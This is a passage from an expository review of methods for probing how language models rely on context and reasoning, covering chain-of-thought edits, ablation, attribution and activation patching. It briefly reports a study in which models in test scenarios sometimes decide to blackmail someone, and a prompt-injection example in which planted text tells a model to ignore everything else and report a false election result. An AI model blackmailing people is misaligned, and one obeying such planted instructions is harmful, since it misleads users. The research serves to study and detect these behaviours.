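An experimenter can also do the reverse and remove an error the model made on its own. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, did this with translations from English into seven languages, using 100 sentences for each. In one case, Qwen3-8B mistranslated a chick's "down" as *plumilla*, a pen nib, in its reasoning and then used that word in its Spanish translation.

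GPT-5.2 judged each chain of thought five times, and an error counted if at least three judgments agreed. It found errors in the reasoning for 73% of Qwen3-8B's translations and 80% of Ministral-3-8B's. The experimenters then edited the reasoning and had the model translate again. The table shows how often the detected error disappeared from the new translation.

| Edit | Qwen3-8B, Spanish | Qwen3-8B, Urdu | Ministral-3-8B, Spanish | Ministral-3-8B, Urdu |
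|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the error as uncertain | 0.0% | 0.5% | 54.5% | 20.0% |
| Remove the error | 6.1% | 0.3% | 61.4% | 41.4% |
| Remove it and reason again from there | 51.2% | 0.3% | 70.3% | 47.1% |
| New reasoning based on a reference translation | 81.7% | 0.3% | 87.1% | 35.2% |

Removing the error almost never helped Qwen3-8B in any of the languages. Bao and Carpuat take this as a sign that the model doesn't depend strongly on individual steps. The remaining steps may instead have carried the same mistake, since later steps build on earlier ones. Reasoning again from the point of removal resolved half the Spanish errors, which fits the second explanation, although overall translation quality fell.

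Ministral-3-8B looks much more responsive, but in Spanish, marking an error as uncertain worked nearly as well as removing it, and neither edit improved overall quality much. The model wrote its first translation in thinking mode and the new one with thinking switched off, and that change alone could have altered the wording. A second translation from the unedited reasoning, scored the same way, would show how many errors disappear without any repair.

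The scoring also has problems. Bilingual annotators confirmed 93.1% of the detected errors in Qwen3-8B's Urdu reasoning but only 50.0% in Spanish, which means many of the Spanish "errors" needed no repair. Reasoning based on the reference improved Qwen3-8B's quality score more in Urdu than in any other language, but it was scored as resolving only 1 of 399 Urdu errors, so the score for resolved errors probably missed real improvements.

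### Whether another model's text counts as the model's own

Bao and Carpuat placed most of the edited reasoning in the prompt and told the model to use it, which makes it ordinary context, like a passage or a caption. The position of a text can change how a model describes it. In a case study, Hao and colleagues put the same decision to omit Abraham Lincoln in three places. When it was in the user's message, the model wrote that the user wanted Lincoln excluded. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred to "the assistant's think section". When it was in the model's own thinking section, and only then, the model wrote that it should itself avoid Lincoln.

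A model may recognize text it didn't write, even when that text is inserted in the right place. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between options such as indie games and blockbusters, then inserted reasoning that argued for the option they usually rejected. When asked afterwards whether any of the text was not its own, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said yes in about 35% of cases, and it never disowned text it had written. With more detailed questioning, it detected 95% of the insertions.

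Recognizing inserted text and resisting it were largely separate. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it hadn't identified the text as foreign. Differences in style mainly affected recognition, and conflicts with a model's preferences mainly affected resistance. A model that rejects a false step may therefore be reacting to its content without suspecting that it was inserted.

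When von Recum and colleagues had models continue each other's edited reasoning, accuracy depended far more on the ability of the model continuing the reasoning than on which model wrote the beginning. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was robust on 65.3% of problems when continuing its own reasoning and 67.1% when continuing QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B was robust on 99.3% when continuing its own reasoning and 97.1% when continuing the smaller model's.

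How well an inserted sentence fits its surroundings may matter more than who wrote it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into models' reasoning in scenarios where the models sometimes decide to blackmail someone. The sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail if they were handwritten, came from another model, or came from a different chain of thought by the same model. Sentences that the model itself had produced at the insertion point, obtained by repeated sampling, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

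Tests that use errors written by another model may therefore understate how much a model relies on its reasoning, because the model can detect that the errors are out of place and ignore them. An experimenter could use the same sampling method to get better errors, by having the model write a step many times, keeping one wrong version and one right one, and continuing from each. This would be difficult on easy problems, where the model seldom makes mistakes and those it does make may be unusual.

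## Deleting context instead of falsifying it

The models Cox and colleagues tested could usually answer without their reasoning, but false reasoning could still mislead them. Deleting a text, or *ablating* it, tests whether the model needed it to reach its output, while falsifying the text tests whether the output follows its content. A model can pass either test and fail the other, as two invented examples show.

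| Sentence in the input | Question | Answer with the sentence | Answer after deletion | Answer after changing Warsaw to London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Poland is Warsaw. | What is the capital of Poland? | Warsaw | Warsaw | London |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | In which city was she born? | Warsaw | "I don't know" | Warsaw |

In the first example, the model remembers the capital without the sentence, but it adopts a false city when the sentence contains one. An experimenter who only deleted the sentence would wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. In the second, the model needs the sentence to know who "she" is, but it remembers where Curie was born and keeps that answer even when the sentence names a false city. Only falsifying the city would therefore miss the sentence's effect.

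### Scoring sentences by removing them

With a long article as context, an experimenter may want to know which sentences the model used. *Leave-one-out* deletion removes one sentence at a time and measures how much less likely the original response becomes. If R is that response, C the context and Q the question, the score of sentence i is

log P(R | C, Q) − log P(R | C without sentence i, Q)

Deleting one sentence at a time takes one extra run per sentence, and it misses repeated facts. If two sentences both give the date of a battle, removing either one leaves the other, so both score about zero.

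Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sentences at once. Their method keeps or drops each sentence at random, with equal probability, and records the probability p of the original response given the remaining text. After a number of such runs, it fits a linear model:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if a run includes sentence i and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The method predicts log-odds because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a linear model's predictions can fall outside that range. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

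Random deletion handles a fact stated twice better than leave-one-out does. If p is 0.9 when at least one of the two sentences is present and 0.1 when both are missing, leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of zero. Ignoring LASSO's penalty, the linear fit gives each a weight of about 2.2, because some runs drop both. But the weight shrinks with more copies. With m copies it is about 4.4 / 2^(m−1), which is below 0.01 for ten copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to work poorly in such cases, and they recommend checking the fit on a few held-out deletions.

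A high score means a sentence contributed to the response, not that it is true or supports the response, so the method can find planted text that has misled a model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context, such as one to ignore everything else and report that a candidate had dropped out of an election. According to their main text, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. Their appendix gives about 99% for Llama-3-8B but only 85% to 90% for Phi-3-mini, depending on the attack type.

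A low score is harder to interpret, because a sentence that supports the response can score near zero if the model can state the fact without it, as in the Poland example. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie, which creates a false claim.

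### The same question with and without the key fact

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested whether models notice that a needed fact is missing. Each of the 3,344 items in their benchmark, PFaithBench, pairs a question with two contexts. The *sufficient* context contains what the model needs to answer, and the *insufficient* one lacks a key part of it. For questions that combine several facts, the researchers replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model rewrote the passage to remove or blur the key fact, and two people checked the result.

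The prompt tells the model to answer only from the context, and to reply "I don't know" if the context is insufficient. *Over-answering* is the share of insufficient contexts on which the model answers anyway, and *over-abstention* is the share of sufficient contexts on which it declines to answer. The last column gives the share of items on which the model both answers correctly from the sufficient context and declines to answer from the insufficient one. All figures are percentages, averaged over the benchmark's four parts. In "thinking" mode, the model reasons at length before answering.

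| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Correct with sufficient context | Right in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3 | 8.6 | 78.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, not thinking | 32.1 | 5.6 | 79.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6 | 2.1 | 81.4 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, not thinking | 27.9 | 6.4 | 78.5 | 55.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 76.5 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6 | 7.7 | 72.8 | 49.5 |
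| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 32.4 |

Zhang and colleagues report 39 results from 27 models, 12 of which were tested both with and without thinking. They say that models over-answer more than they over-abstain in 35 of the 39 results, but their published averages show this in 34. Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode had the highest accuracy when the context was sufficient, but it also answered more than half of the questions whose key fact was missing. Thinking increased over-answering in 10 of the 12 models tested both ways. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible, because it often rewards correct answers and treats abstention as a mistake.

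Models sometimes answered correctly even when the context was insufficient, and in most model families the larger models did so more often. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to parametric knowledge. Lucky guesses could explain part of it, since some questions ask the model to compare two things.

For 791 questions, the benchmark also includes a counterfactual passage, which allows a comparison of deletion with falsification. On 70.7% of these questions, Gemma-4-31B answered correctly from the original passage and abstained when the key fact was missing. With the counterfactual passage, it gave the false answer on 42.1%, abstained on 13.3%, and gave some other answer on the remaining 44.6%. Here, deletion had its expected effect more often than falsification did, as in the Curie example. The test may exaggerate the difference, because the prompt asks for abstention when a fact is missing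 and because the LLM judge, like Lee and colleagues' judges, may have marked some false answers wrong even though the passage supported them.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to answer or abstain, and showed why each question should have both a sufficient and an insufficient context. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with sufficient contexts only for questions that combine several facts, and insufficient ones only for single-fact questions. The model apparently learned to recognize the type of question, since it answered 63% of the multi-fact questions whose key fact was missing and declined 62% of the single-fact questions it could have answered. With paired contexts for both types, these rates fell to 18% and 8%.

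### Output probabilities with and without context

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compared a model's output probabilities with and without context to make it rely more on the context. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model both ways at every word, and favors words that the context makes more likely:

new probability ∝ P(word | context, question) × [P(word | context, question) / P(word | question)]^α

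Both runs also include the words generated so far. The parameter α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at α = 0 the model generates text as usual.

In their example, a document says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that it has won two. Suppose that "two" has a probability of 0.5 with the document and 0.8 without it, and "three" has 0.4 with it and 0.1 without. With α = 1, "two" gets a score of 0.5 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.31 and "three" gets 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6. If we ignore all other words, "three" now has a probability of about 84%.

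Shi and colleagues tested the method on passages that Longpre and colleagues had edited to contain a false answer. LLaMA-30B gave the edited answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. Its accuracy on unedited passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. The method makes a model follow its context more closely whether the context is true or false, so it helps only when the context is more reliable than the model's memory.

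CUB compared seven techniques, including later methods that also adjust the choice of each word, and none worked best on every kind of context.

The ratio in the formula also includes any effect of the input being longer. If a long document makes short answers more likely regardless of its content, context-aware decoding will amplify that tendency too.

### What to put in place of deleted text

Deletion shortens the input as well as removing information. Neutral text can separate the two effects:

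accurate − deleted = (accurate − neutral) + (neutral − deleted)

The difference in scores between accurate and neutral text measures the effect of the content, and the difference between neutral text and no text measures the effect of having any text there. In Deng and colleagues' test on everyday photographs, accurate text raised GPT-4o's score by 10.9 points, of which 10.5 came from the content and 0.4 from the presence of text.

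The result depends on the neutral text not affecting performance itself, and some apparently empty replacements do. *Masking*, for example, leaves the unwanted words in place but prevents the model from attending to them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that masked filler still lowered the performance of Llama and Mistral models, by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens. On a set of programming problems, Llama's performance fell by 50% with masked filler but only 19.4% with blank spaces. The paper concludes that longer input lowers performance even when nothing in it distracts the model.

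*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) offers a different explanation. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler did not lower accuracy when left visible. Masking leaves a long gap between the positions of the words the model can read, and such gaps never occur in training. Masking therefore tests how a model handles an unnatural input as well as how it performs without the text. The size of the effect varies by model.

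Blank spaces aren't a safe substitute either. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with no filler. With filler extending the input to about 4,000 tokens, it scored 57.5% when the filler was visible neutral text, 53.9% when the filler was masked and 36.0% when it was blank spaces.

#### Random documents

Adding ordinary text on unrelated subjects appeared to improve answers in one well-known experiment, even though such text seems a more natural replacement for deleted context. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave models a question from Natural Questions and a passage containing the answer, then added randomly chosen Wikipedia passages. With the useful passage next to the question, Llama2-7B scored 56.4% with no random passages, 48.6% with one and 58.6% with 14. MPT-7B's score rose from 21.5% to as much as 29.3%, while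 Falcon-7B's only fell.

The headline gain of "up to 35%" is relative. Llama2's accuracy rose from 18.7% to 25.3% when the experimenters added 15 random passages to four found by a search system. Reddit posts and strings of random words raised accuracy even more than Wikipedia text did, so the gain can't have come from facts in the added passages.

The gain also depended on the position of the useful passage and the topic of the added ones. When the useful passage was farthest from the question, adding 14 random passages lowered Llama2's accuracy from 56.4% to 35.3%. When it was next to the question, adding ten random passages made almost no difference (55.8%), but adding ten related passages that lacked the answer reduced accuracy to 37.2%. Replacing deleted text with other text on the same topic may therefore distract the model.

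Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these gains and traced much of the effect to the prompt and the limit on reply length. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or a code if no passage contained the answer, and the software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. The table shows the accuracy of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, as the researchers changed this setup one step at a time.

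| Setup | Useful passage only | With 14 random passages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14.6% | 67.9% | +53 |
| Chat formatting added | 67.5% | 35.2% | −32 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 77.7% | 80.8% | +3 |
| Five-token rule and no-answer code removed | 87.0% | 85.1% | −2 |

With the original prompt and no random passages, 73.6% of Llama-3's replies contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by part of the instruction. Adding random passages mostly stopped this, so they appeared to help. Chat formatting also stopped most of the placeholders, but it led to longer replies, which the 15-token limit often cut off before the answer. The limit cut off more replies when the prompt included random passages, so with chat formatting the passages appeared to do harm.

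In the final setup, all five models that Mazuryk and colleagues tested, including Llama2, scored 0.2 to 2.6 points lower with 14 random passages than with none. With a differently worded instruction, Qwen2.5-7B still scored about two points higher with random passages.

The main lesson for experiments with hallucinated text is that if the short, no-context prompt makes a model produce malformed replies, almost any added text may seem useful, including false text. Reading a sample of the baseline's wrong answers would show whether this happened.

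### Deletion inside the network

Researchers also delete parts of a model's computation to find out which parts a task needs. A component, such as an attention head, outputs a list of numbers that later layers use as input. Those layers always need some input, so the experimenter has to choose replacement numbers. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros, *mean ablation* with the component's average output over many inputs, and *resampling ablation* with its output on another randomly chosen input.

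Zero ablation and mean ablation can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Suppose a component outputs 10 whatever the input, and later layers work properly only when they receive a value near 10. Zero ablation disrupts the model and makes the component look essential, even though it carries no information about the input. Mean ablation changes nothing, because the mean output is also 10.

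Replacing a component's output with its mean can also cause problems, because the component may never produce that value. For example, a component that outputs +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest has a mean of 0. Resampling always uses a value the component does produce, but that value may contradict what the other components have computed from the current input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. *Deletion* removes information about the input that the model needed. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. An experimenter measuring how much a component matters wants to count only the damage from deletion.

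To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that disturbs the model least:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(output with the component set to a, normal output)

where L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the average runs over the inputs for the task. They search for a* with gradient descent, the method that also trains the network. This *optimal ablation* can't do more damage on average than the other three methods, because zero and the mean are both constants that the search could have chosen, and resampling only averages over such constants. All four remove the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from the other methods to spoofing.

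They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other methods therefore came from the replacement rather than the missing information.

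The choice of replacement can also reverse a conclusion about how a model works. Researchers had already found a *circuit* for this task by hand, meaning a small set of components and connections that can perform the task without the rest of the network. To test a circuit, an experimenter ablates everything outside it. Under the older ablation methods, an automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% less error than the hand-built one, which made the hand-built circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too aggressive, because it forced the experimenters to keep more components to maintain performance.

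Less damage doesn't always mean a better measurement, though. Optimal ablation fits its constants to the task, so when an experimenter fits hundreds of them at once to test a circuit, the constants may produce some of the performance that the experimenter attributes to the circuit. Testing the same constants on differently worded sentences would help check this.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how natural values can combine into an unnatural state. Suppose that two numbers describe a layer's state, and that in normal use the states fill a disc of radius r around zero. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking one number from each gives (r, r), whose distance from the center is

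√(r² + r²) = 1.41r

so the combined state lies outside the disc, although each number is normal by itself. They also measured this kind of departure in real language models, with three common methods of changing internal values.

Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the departure v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the output is unchanged. In other cases, the unnatural state could activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. If this pathway produces the answer the experimenter expected, the result will seem to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the model's ordinary behavior. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this danger only in small constructed examples, and caution that finding unnatural states in real models doesn't show that earlier conclusions were wrong.

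Copying the replacement from a run on a closely matched text, a form of activation patching, can keep it closer to normal. Li and Janson tried this by changing only the names in each sentence. For the median component, optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as this replacement.

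## Swapping activations between an accurate and a corrupted run

A false sentence can change a model's answer from Warsaw to London, but comparing the two answers doesn't show where in the network the sentence took effect. Researchers can look for that location with *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run into the other instead of ablating them.

A language model passes tokens through a stack of layers, about 30 in many small models. At every token, each layer computes lists of numbers called *activations* and adds them to a running total called the *residual stream*. The model uses the final total at the last token to predict the next word. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

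### Three runs and a recovery score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs. With the Poland example, they would be:

1. *Clean run.* The model reads "The capital of Poland is Warsaw. What is the capital of Poland?" The experimenter stores its activations.
2. *Corrupted run.* The model reads the same text with "London" in place of "Warsaw".
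3. *Patched run.* The model reads the corrupted text again, but the experimenter replaces one activation, such as one head's output at one token, with the stored value from the clean run. The model then computes everything that depends on it as usual.

Repeating the third run for every head or layer gives a map of the places where a clean value brings back the clean answer.

To measure how far the answer moves, experimenters usually compare *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let M be the logit of "Warsaw" minus the logit of "London". Then

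recovery = (M patched − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted)

Suppose M is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The recovery is (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch closes half the gap. It also changes the answer, because a margin of 1 makes Warsaw about 2.7 times as likely as London. A patch that raised M only to −0.5 would leave the answer at London, so counting changed answers would miss its contribution, but its recovery would still be 0.31.

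The score can exaggerate small effects. If the clean and corrupted margins differ by only 0.05, a patch that closes this gap gets a perfect score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also warn that the margin can rise because a patch damages the model. The corrupted run strongly favors London, so almost any disruption will lower London's logit. Looking at the two logits separately reveals this.

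### Restoring the clean answer and breaking it

An experimenter can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and see which patches break the correct answer. This tests whether a clean value is necessary to keep the answer, whereas copying that value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B, that contribute to the answer.

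| How the answer depends on A and B | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| Either is enough | The answer returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

An experimenter who patches in only one direction may therefore miss A. The case in the bottom row occurs in real models, where some "backup" heads take over when another head fails. In one example that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original head appeared less than a third as important as it was.

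Full recovery also doesn't mean that a component computes the answer by itself. Copying the residual stream at the last token of the last layer always gives a recovery of 1, because it already contains the finished answer.

### The same pair of texts for both methods

Patching can only find components whose values differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version locates the parts that represent the language. Neither pair reveals a component that detects that the answer should be a place, because the answer should be a place in both runs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) accordingly says that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task.

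Differences between badly matched texts, such as one caption being longer or more confident, therefore distort H minus F and also cause patching to identify components that respond to those differences. Patching also needs the texts to line up token by token, because it copies the value at one position into the same position in the other run. Texts that differ only in the name of a city usually line up this way, but separately written captions don't.

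*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* uses one set of pairs for both methods. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python programs with accurate comments or function names, then made two misleading versions of each. One changed a word in the description, such as "even" to "odd", and the other changed the code. Every change kept the token count the same for all four models. When asked what a program would output, the models' accuracy was 39.7 percentage points lower on the misleading versions, and many of their errors matched the description.

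The researchers then patched the residual stream, one token and one layer at a time. Recovery was about 1.0 at the changed word around layer 2 and at the last token around layers 23 to 26. A few other tokens in the program reached a median of 0.52 around layers 10 and 11. Only these middle-layer results are very informative about how the models work, because patching the changed word in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word back, and patching the last token in a late layer is almost the same as copying the answer. Even the 0.52 is somewhat inflated, since it uses each token's best layer and leaves out tokens that scored below 0.3. The drop in accuracy is also larger than ordinary code would produce, because the researchers kept only pairs that misled at least one of the models.

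Yuan and colleagues predicted reasoning errors from a model's internal values and tested whether this error signal affects the reasoning. They took mathematics problems that a model had solved correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, and copied activations from the correct solution into a new one. Accuracy fell from 65% to 35% in the smaller of two models, and to 0% when they blended the two sets of values equally. They conclude that the signal plays no causal part in the reasoning. But two solutions to one problem have different words at the same position, so the copying might have disrupted the model whether or not the signal mattered.

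Comparing even well-matched inputs can miss heads that affect the answer. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, had Gemma 2-2B complete three-word patterns whose last word repeats the first. The model was right 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. Copying the outputs of selected heads from the ten-example run into a matched one-example run raised accuracy to 88%. Wessel suggests that the remaining 11 points depend on heads that the search missed. The search compared this pattern with one whose last word repeats the second, so it couldn't detect heads that serve both patterns.

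### Replacing words or adding noise

Activation patching grew out of *causal mediation analysis*, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied this method to language models, treating parts of the network as the intermediate variables. Other researchers call the swap an *interchange intervention*, particularly when testing whether a network's internal values act like the variables of a simpler algorithm.

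In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a version of this method that needs only one text. They ran a model on a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, then added large random noise to the numbers representing the subject's name and restored the clean values piece by piece. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers did the most to recover the correct answer, and Meng and colleagues proposed that models recall facts there.

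Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts, corrupting the subject either with noise or by replacing it with a similar subject. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but with replacement the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. Part of the original peak also came from restoring several neighboring layers at once, which gave a maximum 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

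They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in training. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small on the task that Li and Janson used, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Three heads normally direct 58% of their attention to Mary, the correct answer. If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the heads behave normally but attend to John instead. If noise replaces it, they split their attention between Mary (26%) and John (21%). Restoring an earlier group of heads brought the correct answer back fully after the name swap, but only about halfway after noise.

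Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words instead of adding noise where possible, though they don't call the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak. The results also depend on which words are corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" usually revealed only one of the three heads, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

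### Text edits and patches on the same reasoning steps

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared the two methods directly by altering the same steps of a model's reasoning in the text and in the activations. Their problems are fictitious inputs, in the form of chains of facts about invented names. A made-up example in the same form is:

The guide of Velk is Brusom. The rival of Brusom is Tandry. The rival of Olpet is Mirgan. Who is the rival of the guide of Velk?

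The model should write "Step 1: Brusom", "Step 2: Tandry" and then the answer, Tandry. If step 1 were Olpet instead, the answer would be Mirgan. The experimenter knows in advance which wrong answer this change to step 1 should produce, because the list also contains the fact about Olpet's rival.

For the text edit, the experimenters replaced the name in a step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. For the patch, they gave the model a list in which the guide of Velk was Olpet, so that it wrote "Step 1: Olpet" itself, and stored the activations at that name. Then they ran the original problem with "Step 1: Brusom" still in the text, but in one layer they replaced the residual stream at "Brusom" with the stored values. In both tests, they counted a step as used only if the answer changed to the predicted one.

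They wrote 250 problems with two to six steps and kept the ones the model solved in the required format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B. The table gives Qwen3-4B's results at layer 8, their main layer for patching.

| Intervention | Answer changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Stated step edited in the text | 88.2% |
| Stated step patched | 76.9% |
| Original fact in the prompt patched | 83% |
| Same values patched at a random position | 11.3% |
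| Patch applied after the answer | 0% |

The random-position control measures how often the patched values change the answer regardless of where they are inserted. Patching after the answer had no effect, as expected. The experimenters also patched in a name from an unrelated problem, and the model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases.

The two main figures cover slightly different sets of cases (873 and 851), so the matched comparison is more precise. In 111 cases, only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 only the patch did. The difference is (111 − 14) / 851, or 11.4 percentage points. If the tests were equally effective, those 125 cases should have split about evenly, so chance is not a plausible explanation for such an uneven split.

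The gap was 20.2 points on two-step problems and 6.6 on six-step ones. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching worked in 54.8% of cases and text edits in 67.6%. Its patching success rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that the smaller model's stated steps become less relevant to its answers as problems get harder. But the smaller model solved only 120 of the 250 problems in the required format, so its results come from a narrower selection.

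#### Two readings of the gap

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its reasoning, because the edits create some of the reliance they are used to measure. After an edit, the model can reread a transcript that now conflicts with the facts in the prompt, and it may follow the altered step even if it would normally have reached the answer another way.

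However, a model also rereads its earlier steps in ordinary runs, where the text hasn't been edited, and this is the most obvious way for a step to affect the answer. The gap could instead arise because patching one layer misses some of the routes for that effect. With a patch at layer 8, the original word "Brusom" is still in the input, and later tokens could already have picked up information from it in lower layers. The model then receives a mixture of Brusom and Olpet. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch also covers only part of the name.

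The prompt-fact control favors this second explanation. The model can't solve the problem without the fact that Brusom is the guide of Velk, yet patching that fact produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. That is 17 points short of a complete effect, a larger shortfall than the 11.4-point gap. Some of the shortfall may be ordinary mistakes, since the model had to write its reasoning again after this patch.

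The experimenters could separate these causes by reporting how often the model gave the predicted answer when they changed the fact in the prompt's text. If the model did so 95% of the time, patching would have missed 12 points on a fact the model had to use, and a gap of 11.4 points on the stated steps would need no further explanation. If the model did so only 83% of the time, patching would have missed nothing, and the case that text edits overstate reliance would be much stronger.

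It would help to repeat the comparison using only names of equal length, and then to patch several layers at once. If the gap shrinks, incomplete patching caused at least the part that disappeared. It would also help to report results for the last step separately. The experimenters must have included this step, because there are too many cases otherwise, and changing it mainly tests whether the model copies its final line into the answer. In two-step problems, where the gap is widest, half the steps are last steps.

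Until someone runs these checks, 76.9% is better understood as what patching one layer could detect than as the true share of steps the model used. The experiment also covers only one family of small models and one artificial task.

### Heads that favor context or memory

Researchers have also looked for the components that determine whether a model answers with a false statement from the context or a remembered fact. In their capitals experiment, Yu and colleagues identified "memory heads", which push the model towards the remembered city, and "in-context heads", which push it towards the one in the prompt. Turning down the output of a single memory head switched more than 80% of the answers to the in-context city. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extended the idea by scoring every head's importance for each kind of answer and labeling the top 5% for each "memory heads" or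 "context heads", which gives 60 of each in GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that such labels can depend on how the prompt presents the false claim. They tested Gemma-2b on capital cities, giving the false city either in one sentence or in a coherent, persuasive paragraph. The table shows how the probability of the false city changed when they set a single head's output to zero. It lists the four heads whose removal raised that probability most in the single-sentence test.

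| Head removed (layer, number) | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads switched roles between tests. Removing head 3 in layer 9, for example, helped the false city when the claim was a sentence (+0.13) but hurt it when the claim was a paragraph (−0.17). Choosing the heads by their scores on single sentences would make their effects look smaller in another test, but it wouldn't explain this reversal. The paper confusingly calls all four "context heads" because removing them promotes the context, even though removing a head that normally favors the context should do the opposite.

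Removing more components at once didn't reliably help more. With the false paragraph, the probability of the true capital was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when the researchers removed the head or other component whose removal helped most, to 0.24 when they removed the top three, and to only 0.14 when they removed the top ten. Fouilhé and colleagues cite these findings as evidence that the heads reported by Yu and colleagues don't generalize well. Zero ablation can itself do damage, so it would be worth patching the same heads with values from a matched accurate paragraph to see whether the reversal remains.

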